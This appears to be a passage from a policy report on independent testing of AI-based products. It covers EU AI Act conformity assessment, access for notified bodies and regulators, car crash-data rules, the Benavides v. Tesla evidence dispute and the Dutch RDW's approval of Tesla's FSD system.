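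In *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026), the testers' association TÜV-Verband warns that national accreditation bodies are not always ready when new EU rules take effect, and gives the AI Act as an example. Some do not yet accept applications or lack qualified assessors, so notified bodies can't start work and manufacturers have to wait, which hurts small firms most. The paper doesn't say how long the waits are or how many organisations are waiting for accreditation, so we can't tell how bad the bottleneck is. The postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems should relieve some of the pressure.

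TÜV-Verband wants testing organisations to have an automatic right to seek accreditation in another EU country if their own cannot provide it in time. That would probably shorten the queue, but it could also let testers look for the most lenient accreditor, as Gujarat's plants looked for lenient auditors. The association insists that the examination would remain just as thorough, but this would depend on all the national bodies applying the same standard.

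Poor pay can cause a shortage of experts. Before the experiment, many of Gujarat's most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't do accurate work at the market price. When the researchers offered 45,000 rupees per audit, they got more applicants than they needed. Gujarat already had qualified environmental engineers doing other work. Higher fees would presumably attract people to AI testing too, but more slowly, because specialists in driving models are scarce and carmakers compete for them.

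## What does the law make manufacturers show to testers?

Even a tester whom the manufacturer did not choose or pay can judge only the evidence she gets. Manufacturers have little reason to volunteer their most revealing records, so testers depend heavily on what the law requires manufacturers to show. The EU AI Act gives some testers a right to access a manufacturer's training data and, as a last resort, the model itself. This will help testers of medical software but not testers of cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle law.

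### When a system is legally high-risk

A system can be legally high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include recognising faces at a distance, sorting job applications and deciding who receives public benefits. A manufacturer (the Act calls it the "provider") can exempt a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The manufacturer makes this judgement itself but has to document it and register the system. It can't exempt a system that profiles people.

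*Article 6* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act sets two conditions for product-related AI to count as high-risk. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, and the product must need a third-party assessment before sale. Software that looks for tumours in scans normally meets both conditions.

The Digital Omnibus on AI tried to narrow the term "safety component" in July 2026. Its formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception is so broad that the change probably makes little difference to driver assistance.

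The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count lane assistance as a safety component, even if a carmaker sells it as a comfort feature, because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. They also count gas appliance software meant only to save fuel as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

### When the manufacturer may assess itself

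For nearly all the uses in Annex III, the manufacturer assesses its own system. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, as reproduced by Springlex, lists three steps. The manufacturer first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. No outsider has to see any of this before the system goes on sale.

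The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. *Article 43*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows their makers to use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards written at the Commission's request) or the Commission's own equivalent specifications. If neither exists, or the company has followed them only in part, a notified body must carry out the assessment described in Annex VII.

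The company may choose any notified body, which encourages the auditor shopping seen in Gujarat. The Act requires an applicant to declare in writing that it has not made the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they have refused or withdrawn. Neither safeguard stops a company from going to a lenient body first. But if police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place, and the company cannot choose its assessor.

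Makers of lifts, toys or medical devices follow the assessment procedure in the law for their product. That procedure will also cover the AI Act's requirements. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its product without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards in full. The 2026 amendment confirms that this option remains when the product contains high-risk AI, if the manufacturer also applies standards covering all the AI requirements. A toy can therefore be legally high-risk without any outsider having tested it, which falls far short of what TÜV-Verband demanded in 2023.

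### What a notified body may demand

*Annex VII*, in the European Commission's edition, gives the notified body these rights:

| What it can see or do | Condition |
|---|---|
| Read the technical documentation | None; it comes with the application |
| Have full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate | Relevant, and limited to what its task requires |
| Require further evidence or further tests from the manufacturer | Needed for a proper assessment |
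| Run its own tests | Obligatory if the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy it |
| Examine the model, including its parameters | Necessary, and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |
| Visit the places where the company develops and tests the system, and carry out periodic audits | Part of monitoring the quality management system |

Most of these rights also apply to products with their own safety law. Until July 2026, notified bodies for such products could rely on the Act for data, tests and the model, but not for visits and audits. The amendment added those two rights, though it mostly postponed or eased manufacturers' duties. The addition may change little in practice, since laws such as the one on medical devices already provide for audits.

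TÜV-Verband had asked for source code and training data. The Act gives notified bodies access to the training data and, in exceptional cases, the model's weights. It does not mention source code among their rights. For a learned system, the weights are more useful than the source code.

The condition for examining the model is hard to meet because a notified body has to show that everything else was insufficient, and it may need the model to find that out. In Goyal and colleagues' simulations, for example, the predictions alone did not reveal that answers had been substituted.

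The list does not explicitly mention records from customers' use. A notified body can probably request them as "further evidence", but it has to know what to ask for. The FAA did not know to ask about Boeing's simulator trial. The AI Act provides for fines when a company answers a request incompletely, but these fines do not cover records that nobody requested.

### Authorities that check products on sale

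Each EU country has market-surveillance authorities, which check products that are already on sale. These authorities may be the first outsiders to see the evidence for systems that manufacturers assessed themselves.

*Article 74* of the EU's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as their task requires it. They can obtain source code only if they need it to judge conformity and if tests and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A general EU regulation on market surveillance from 2019 also lets them buy products under a false identity and take them apart. This would be useful against a manufacturer that behaves like Volkswagen, because it can't prepare a special version for a customer it doesn't recognise as a tester.

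### Updates and start dates

The final Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", as TÜV-Verband had wanted. It defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A manufacturer that described monthly retraining in its original application may therefore not need a new assessment, even though each new version could have new weaknesses. Certificates expire after at most five years for products and four years for the uses in Annex III.

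None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original start | Start now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, even if only one unit has been sold. A company that sells one copy of a diagnostic program in July 2028 can go on selling the same version for years without meeting the AI Act's requirements. The exemption helps a company less if it changes its software often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

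Notified bodies need the extra time too. Those that already assess products such as medical devices may check the AI requirements under their existing status if their designating authority has confirmed certain points, including their independence and competence. But they must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### Medical software

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers can generally assess only devices in the lowest risk class, Class I, by themselves. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment, such as a program that marks suspected lung tumours on scans, belongs at least to the next class, IIa, so a notified body must assess it. If a wrong result could cause serious or irreversible harm, as a missed tumour can, the software belongs to a class above IIa.

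The notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. After certifying the product, it audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

From August 2028, the notified body will also be able to use the AI Act to demand the scans used to train the model. If it finds that 95% of them came from one brand of scanner, it can ask for test results on scans from another brand. If the company has none, or its tests are unconvincing, the notified body must run its own tests on the software.

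A notified body may need data that the manufacturer did not supply. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, expects its members to need manufacturers' data sets and, if necessary, independent ones for additional tests. Outside data exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model. Even with a right to see the manufacturer's scans, someone still has to collect independent ones from hospitals that took no part in the development and make sure that their use complies with data protection law.

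### Why cars are different

Section A of Annex I to the AI Act lists the laws on lifts, toys, medical devices and similar products, and the Act's requirements apply directly to these products. Section B lists the laws on cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. Under Regulation 2026/1744, only a few articles of the Act apply to Section B products, mainly the classification rule, a provision on road trials and similar tests, and amendments to other laws.

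So the law can classify lane assistance as high-risk with almost no direct consequences. The carmaker does not have to follow Annex VI or VII, and a technical service can't use Annex VII to demand the system's training images. Lawmakers chose this arrangement to avoid interfering with vehicles' existing approval procedures and authorities.

The AI Act's requirements are supposed to reach cars through vehicle law instead. *Article 107*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the Commission to take them into account when it issues detailed rules on AI safety components under the type-approval regulation. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. *Article 109*, in the same edition, repeats the clause for rules under the EU's vehicle-safety regulation, but the article it amends deals with automated vehicles, not driver assistance.

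These clauses have applied since 27 July 2026. They neither require the Commission to write new rules nor set a deadline. The recitals, the explanatory part of the 2026 regulation, say only that vehicle law and the other laws in Section B will incorporate the requirements "in due course".

The same regulation is much stricter about machinery. The Commission must adopt AI requirements for machines that apply by 2 August 2028, and these must "reflect" the Act's requirements, not just take them into account. They must also cover the manufacturer's quality management, log storage, monitoring of products in use and reporting of serious incidents. The clauses for vehicles mention none of these four duties, although logs and incident reports are among the most useful evidence about driver assistance. There is no obvious reason for makers of robotic lawnmowers to face a firmer deadline than makers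 of cars that steer themselves, though lawmakers may have assumed that existing vehicle rules were adequate.

The amendment did add one option for vehicles. EU countries may let manufacturers test high-risk AI from Section B in real conditions to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. The manufacturer and the authority must first agree on a test plan. This is odd because a carmaker could test its system against requirements it does not yet have to meet. The manufacturer runs the tests, so this is first-party testing under an authority's supervision.

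The EU's vehicle type-approval regulation, adopted in 2018 after the Volkswagen scandal, entitles approval authorities and their technical services to the software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work. They don't have to try everything else first, as testers do under the AI Act. The rule suits cases like Volkswagen's, where the cheating was written into the code. Whether "software and algorithms" include a model's weights is debatable, and training pictures hardly count as either. But an authority can also ask how the company developed the system and refuse approval if the answers are poor, so a determined authority may get more than the wording guarantees.

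### The United States

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before sale. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later buys some cars and has them tested. No federal standard specifies how a Level 2 system must steer through traffic, so the manufacturer has little to certify about the system's most difficult task.

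NHTSA's main power is to investigate suspected defects. During an investigation, it can compel a company to hand over records and, if it finds a defect, order a recall. It may see more than a European technical service does before approval, because it can ask about particular crashes, many of which it learns about from reports that manufacturers have to file. But NHTSA gets this evidence after customers and bystanders have been exposed to the risk. Independent testers such as IIHS have no comparable right to the records.

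### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that can drive themselves without human supervision. Driver-assistance systems still go through ordinary type approval, although the Act lets the government reserve certain marketing terms for self-driving vehicles. The government plans to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

Under the Act, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can be used as a self-driving vehicle. The safety principles used in that decision must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the authorisation can require the company to collect and share data for as long as the vehicle is in use. The government can also demand further information.

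The company commits a crime if it gives the government false information about safety or withholds information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This addresses the problem that a tester may not know what to ask for. A company that withheld a result like the one from Boeing's simulator might be committing an offence.

The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what happened and reduce future risks, not to assign blame. Air accident investigators work the same way. Engineers may speak more openly to such inspectors than to a prosecutor, though the threat of criminal charges could still discourage them.

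### China

A car model needs approval from China's industry ministry before sale, and laboratories designated by the authorities do the tests. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened the rules for driver assistance. Carmakers must now file software updates with the ministry before sending them to customers' cars. This gives the authorities a record of which version is on the road, which neither American self-certification nor a single test before sale provides.

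In September 2025 the ministry published a draft compulsory national standard for Level 2 systems, planned for 2027. The draft goes further than an ordinary braking test by requiring the car to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes on the road, and to record data about the system's use. Such a standard would make test results easier to compare, but manufacturers can train their models for a published test.

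### The five approaches compared

| System | Who assesses it | When | What the assessor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software, EU | Notified body | Before sale, then regular audits | Documentation; from August 2028 also training data and, as a last resort, the model |
| Driver assistance, EU | Approval authority or technical service | Before sale | The car, documentation, and software and algorithms it considers necessary; no explicit right to training data |
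| Driver assistance, US | Manufacturer | Before sale; NHTSA may step in later | Company records, if NHTSA investigates |
| Self-driving cars, UK (planned for 2027) | Government | Before use and throughout it | Safety information that the company may not withhold, and data from use |
| Driver assistance, China | Designated laboratories and the ministry | Before sale; updates filed before release | The car, documentation and update filings |

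## What does a car with driver assistance record, and who can read it?

Cars with driver assistance produce far more data than they store, and a tester's right to demand records is of little use if the car never kept them. After a crash, the most complete copy of the data is often on the manufacturer's server.

### From the cameras to the archive

A car with eight cameras of 1,280 by 960 pixels, each taking 30 pictures a second, would produce about three terabytes of uncompressed images an hour. The driving computer uses these images, and radar signals if the car has radar, to detect objects, predict their movement and calculate steering and braking commands. It then overwrites nearly all of the data. Some cars save a short excerpt when they detect a crash and upload it to the manufacturer.

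The law also requires two much simpler recorders. The event data recorder, usually part of the airbag control unit, stores a few seconds of data around a crash. All new passenger cars in the EU have needed one since July 2024. The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) records when the system took over and when the driver did. It is compulsory only for automated systems (Level 3 and above). The details of both recorders in this table come largely from an overview of EU and German law by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

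| Store | Contents | Trigger and duration | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving computer | Pictures, detected objects, steering and braking commands | Runs continuously and overwrites most data; a crash may save an excerpt | The manufacturer; police can seize the computer but may need help to read it |
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking, severity of the impact, seat belts, airbags | A crash; the record stays in memory if an airbag fired | Authorities and their experts; others generally need the owner's consent |
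| DSSAD | Times of switches between driver and system, in Germany also positions | Each switch; in Germany six months, or three years after an accident | Authorities; in Germany also other parties to an accident, through the owner |
| Manufacturer's server | Whatever the car uploads | Largely the manufacturer's choice | The manufacturer; the owner, within limits; courts and regulators |

Investigators can read the event data recorder through the car's diagnostic socket, or directly from the unit if the crash destroyed the socket. The recorder is not allowed to store the full vehicle identification number, and its data may be used only to investigate accidents and improve safety. It would show that a car did not brake for the man with the cardboard box, but it holds no pictures, so it would not show whether the camera model had missed him.

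In that crash, the recorder might not store anything. Under the UN's technical rules, it starts when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when a device such as an airbag fires. Hitting an 80-kilogram man slows an 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 60 km/h by less than 3 km/h.

The DSSAD rule also leaves a gap, because it doesn't require Level 2 cars to record who was steering. A Level 2 driver is responsible throughout, so lawmakers may have seen no need for that record. But anyone who wants to know whether the software or the driver made a mistake still needs the information, and it usually has to come from the manufacturer.

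### The extended vehicle

Carmakers generally prefer to give outsiders data through their own servers instead of letting them connect to the car. They call this model the "extended vehicle". It has a security advantage, since someone who can only query a server cannot send commands directly to the brakes. But it is a problem for anyone investigating the manufacturer, because the manufacturer decides what the car uploads, can see who asks for which records, and may be the only one able to compare the copy on the server with the original.

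Under one proposal, a neutral trust centre, rather than the carmaker, would manage access to the data. The German carmakers' association, VDA (2025), promotes its own concept, ADAXO, for providing the data.

EU law already limits carmakers' control over access for repairs. In October 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Fiat Chrysler could not make independent workshops register and connect to its server before using the diagnostic socket. Taylor Wessing concludes that security concerns don't generally excuse a manufacturer from giving the access the law guarantees. However, the ruling covers repair information and doesn't entitle anyone to a driving computer's records.

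### What the EU Data Act changed

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. The user of a car is typically its owner or lessee. Users get the data free and can have them sent to someone else, such as a workshop or a university, although the manufacturer may charge that recipient a reasonable fee. Manufacturers can still route all the data through their own servers, but they no longer decide alone who receives them.

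The law covers raw data and data the manufacturer has merely made usable, but not new information the manufacturer has derived from them with complex software. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) explains how this applies to driver assistance.

| Users can obtain | Users cannot obtain |
|---|---|
| Raw pictures from the cameras | Detected and classified objects |
| Radar signals before object detection | Predicted paths of other road users |
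| Brake pressure, steering angle, speed | Emergency-braking decisions and lane-keeping commands |
| Whether the assistance was active | The system's assessment of risk |

With the owner's consent, a tester could ask for the camera pictures and brake pressure from the car that hit the man with the box. She could establish that the assistance was on and that nobody braked. She could not find out that the camera model had given the man a score of 0.4, or whether the planning software had predicted that he would wait at the kerb. The Data Act gives her some of what is called outside-the-box access to models, but no grey-box access.

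Her request also fails if the data no longer exist. Manufacturers must provide data that they hold or could obtain without disproportionate effort, even if they have chosen not to upload them. But they need not provide data that the car deletes immediately after processing, which probably include most camera pictures. The Commission only encourages manufacturers to consider independent service providers when deciding what data the car should keep. Manufacturers can also refuse some requests to protect security or trade secrets, though Taylor Wessing stresses that these exceptions are narrow. The Commission's reading of the law is not binding, so the courts may eventually distinguish between raw and derived data differently.

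Because the right belongs to the user, a tester who wants to study a whole fleet has to recruit owners. Even a basic test of the collision rate needs six million kilometres of driving, which would take 400 owners a year if each drove 15,000 kilometres with the system on. Volunteers may also drive more carefully than other owners.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

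The car's computer assembled what Tesla calls a snapshot, a package of data, including video, from before the crash. Tesla can use a snapshot to make an "augmented video" of what the car detected and how it responded. Within about three minutes, the car had uploaded the snapshot, Tesla's server had confirmed receipt, and the car had marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. An event data recorder could have shown the car's speed and braking, but not what its cameras had detected.

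Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued, and from May 2023 they asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla gave them video from the forward-facing camera and some logs but said it could not find a snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) reports Tesla's explanation that it had searched its servers for the identification numbers of the driving computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the package.

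The car's own computers were still with the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a police investigator had taken them to a Tesla service centre two months after the crash. He testified that a technician there told him the data were corrupted. The technician stated that he had never switched on the driving computer, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that contradicted it. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, said that switching the computer on could have started automatic updates and overwritten the snapshot.

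The plaintiffs obtained the computers in August 2024. Tesla suggested powering up the driving computer to see what it held, but the two sides eventually agreed that the plaintiffs' experts could work from a copy of its memory. In October, a hacker known as greentheonly opened the copy and within minutes found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Deleted data can often be recovered because a computer that deletes a file usually removes only the reference to it. The contents remain until new data overwrite them.

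Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. It called its failure to produce the data an honest mistake, and its lawyer said the company had been "clumsy". The plaintiffs accused it of hiding evidence, and Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) agrees with them. An Autopilot manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy on the central database. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

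Either explanation is a problem for a tester who depends on the manufacturer's server. If Tesla's account is right, a company can search in good faith and still wrongly tell an outsider that decisive evidence doesn't exist. The plaintiffs could disprove Tesla's answer only because the police had kept the computers for more than five years. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

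The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, it would have covered those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said the logs would show that the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before the impact. Electrek reported from the trial that Moore found a map entry marking the area as restricted for automatic steering, but no record of an urgent warning to take over.

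Both sides used this evidence to make compatible arguments. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company now faces $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

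Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company in the case, lists the appeal as pending. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The Data Act would have helped the family only a little if the crash had happened in Europe today. McGee, as the car's user, could have asked for the raw pictures or allowed the family to receive them, but the victims had no such right. Even with McGee's help, the family could not have used the Act to obtain the car's object detections, which the jury saw in the augmented video. The family would still have needed a court or the police.

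### What American carmakers must report

Lawsuits bring out the details of a few crashes, years later. NHTSA collects less detailed information about many more. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and requires the companies it names to report certain crashes until April 2028. For a Level 2 system, a crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if at least one of these things happened:

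- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles

The company has five days to report a crash after learning of it, even from a news report or a lawsuit. It can face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. If a crash's only reportable consequence is that a vehicle needs towing, it must now be reported only for automated systems. Before the amendment, such crashes also had to be reported for Level 2 systems, so a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 would not by itself show that driver assistance had become safer.

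NHTSA receives the complete report, but companies may ask it to keep three fields from the public as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was on the kind of road and in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The order tells companies to limit such requests to the specific information that needs protection.

Lambert (2026) calculated in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla redacts 99.9% of its crash narratives, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact practically none. It's hard to believe that nearly all of Tesla's narratives contain trade secrets when its competitors publish theirs, though some may well do. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, supports the reporting programme in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving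 Systems* but objects to the redactions, because narratives help researchers understand how a crash occurred.

### Two Teslas that stopped on the motorway

The public reports still contain the city, the month, the time, the car model and its speed before the crash. Lambert, who edits the electric-car website Electrek, uses these details to match redacted reports to fatal crashes in the local news. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of the matches.

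On the evening of 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla reported a speed of 0 mph in both cases and said it had verified that driver assistance was engaged, but all three optional fields in its reports are blacked out.

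Several explanations fit this information. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. It may have stopped the car on purpose because the driver no longer responded, in which case the question is whether it should have tried to reach the hard shoulder. Or the driver may have braked, since "engaged" under the order can mean that the system was on 20 seconds before the impact but off when the car stopped.

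These explanations call for different remedies, and in the last case the software may have done nothing wrong. The narratives might show which explanation is right, or Tesla may not know either. Without the version, outsiders also can't tell whether the two cars ran the same software or whether a later update changed it. NHTSA can read the narratives and demand the underlying records, but everyone else has to wait for an investigation or a lawsuit. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes as part of the same project, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

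### Why the reports give no crash rate

Lambert found that Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, with almost 4,000 crashes. Lambert believes that Teslas also cover more distance with driver assistance than any other make. The reports don't establish that Tesla's system is the most dangerous, because the order does not require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive.

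Suppose one carmaker reports 100 crashes in a billion kilometres and another reports 10 in 20 million. The first accounts for 91% of the reports, but it has one crash per 10 million kilometres, while the second has one per 2 million. Anyone who saw only the reports, without the distances driven, would wrongly conclude that the first carmaker was the more dangerous one.

Manufacturers' crash counts are not fully comparable. A manufacturer whose cars send it data after a crash, as Tesla's do, learns of crashes that another company would hear of only if the owner complained. NHTSA warns that manufacturers without such a connection may never learn of some reportable crashes. A company could therefore lower its count by collecting less data. One crash can also lead to several reports, for instance if both the carmaker and a supplier file one.

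Of these gaps, the lack of distance figures would be the easiest to close. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that does research for the American government, pooled the mileage of individual cars from several manufacturers to study how well driver assistance prevents crashes. Some figures came over the mobile network and others from visits to dealers, but the results still agreed with earlier studies. In 2026 IIHS, the insurers' safety institute, asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. To be useful for Level 2, these reports would have to separate the distance driven with the system on from the distance driven with it off, and driving on motorways from driving on city streets.

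## What did regulators and the public see of Tesla's system in Europe?

Unlike NHTSA, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW could question Tesla and test FSD Supervised for about 18 months before the first Dutch owner used the system. RDW approved it in April 2026 and has since described its work in outline, but by October it had not published its test data. EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to accept RDW's conclusion.

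### The rule and the exemption

EU approval for cars relies partly on technical rules that countries agree at the United Nations. UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", its term for Level 2 systems. It sets requirements for the system and for driver monitoring, and obliges manufacturers to monitor cars in use and report to the authority. The UN updates the regulation through numbered series of amendments, and was preparing a broader 02 series when RDW approved Tesla's system.

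According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026), FSD Supervised does not fully comply with the regulation. The road-safety group ETSC thinks the system goes beyond even the 02 series. In a letter to the authority, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC objects particularly to hands-off driving and to manoeuvres that the system starts by itself.

A carmaker whose new technology doesn't fit the rules can ask for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation. It must explain the conflict and present test results proving that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own country, which other EU countries may recognise. Approval for the whole EU needs a vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65%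 of the population, must agree. If the vote fails, the provisional approvals lapse after six months. According to RDW, Ford used Article 39 before Tesla to get its hands-off motorway system, BlueCruise, approved.

Tesla therefore had to prove only that its system is at least as safe as the rules it departs from, not that it makes roads safer. The most useful comparison is with driver assistance that follows those rules. Comparing the system with the average human driver, or with an old car that has no assistance, doesn't show whether it meets that requirement.

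The vote also matters to other carmakers. If the countries agree, Article 40 obliges the Commission to start adapting the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that this turns a vote on one product into a major policy decision, made by a committee that meets in private and gives outsiders no formal way to comment. The complaint seems fair, although the UN's other members would still have to accept any amendment.

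### From the first tests to the vote

Tesla wrote to RDW about the system in November 2024. RDW later described the work that followed as a "joint intensive testing programme". RDW normally doesn't comment on pending applications because the information is market-sensitive, but Tesla repeatedly announced dates. Heise's *Tesla FSD in the EU* reports that RDW qualified Tesla's suggestion that approval would come in February 2026.

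RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026. Four days later, a Tesla policy manager was lobbying Swedish officials to approve the system too, before any regulator there had reviewed documentation on it, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised the Dutch approval by 12 June, according to ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). By early December, Jakobi counted twelve countries, not including Germany. Italy was the most recent.

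The committee first discussed the application on 5 May. According to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026), Dutch officials gave a presentation at that session and the committee did not vote. A second discussion also ended without a vote, and the vote expected in October slipped to December. The December meeting then moved from the 1st to the 7th and finally to the 15th, and *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason.

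Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's inhabitants, so if both had voted no, Tesla would have needed nearly every other country. In October the German transport minister called for fast approval. His ministry had agreed with Tesla that the system may exceed the speed limit by up to 10% (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). The French minister had refused the system in July, but on 4 December he announced that France would vote for it (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*). France had said in September that it would run its own tests. Its ministry has now asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*).

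### Was RDW independent?

RDW's own tests count as third-party testing. But Tesla could choose which country's authority to apply to, and under European rules the manufacturer pays for the work. Companies in Gujarat's old audit market also chose and paid their auditors.

In October 2026 Reuters published an investigation based on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven European countries. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the part about the Dutch regulator, RDW. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical", and that Tesla's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether it met the date.

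In April 2025 Tesla also disputed RDW's bill of €365,000 for five months of work, calling it an "extremely high cost". It said it would withhold payment until RDW had accounted for every employee's hours, and it objected to paying for five RDW employees to visit its factory near Berlin. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort".

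The bill was small for a carmaker. At the same monthly rate, 18 months of work would cost about €1.3 million, or €33 for each of the nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas that had the system by June. A bill of that size was probably a bigger problem for RDW if it went unpaid than it was for Tesla to pay.

RDW also made concessions on the testing itself. Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough and that no inspector needed to travel to watch the tests, and RDW offered to monitor part of them remotely. An inspector on a video link can see whether the car brakes but can't easily check how the company prepared it. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) reports that RDW also agreed to tell Tesla in advance about planned tests and the names of the safety drivers. There may be practical reasons for advance notice on a closed track, but it removes the surprise that would catch a manufacturer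 behaving like Volkswagen.

When Tesla resisted a meeting about software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority didn't want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question Tesla's process. This looks like the most worrying concession because an update can change the system after the tests, though it may be less serious because separate UN rules require carmakers to hold a certificate for their update process. The employee may have considered the matter settled.

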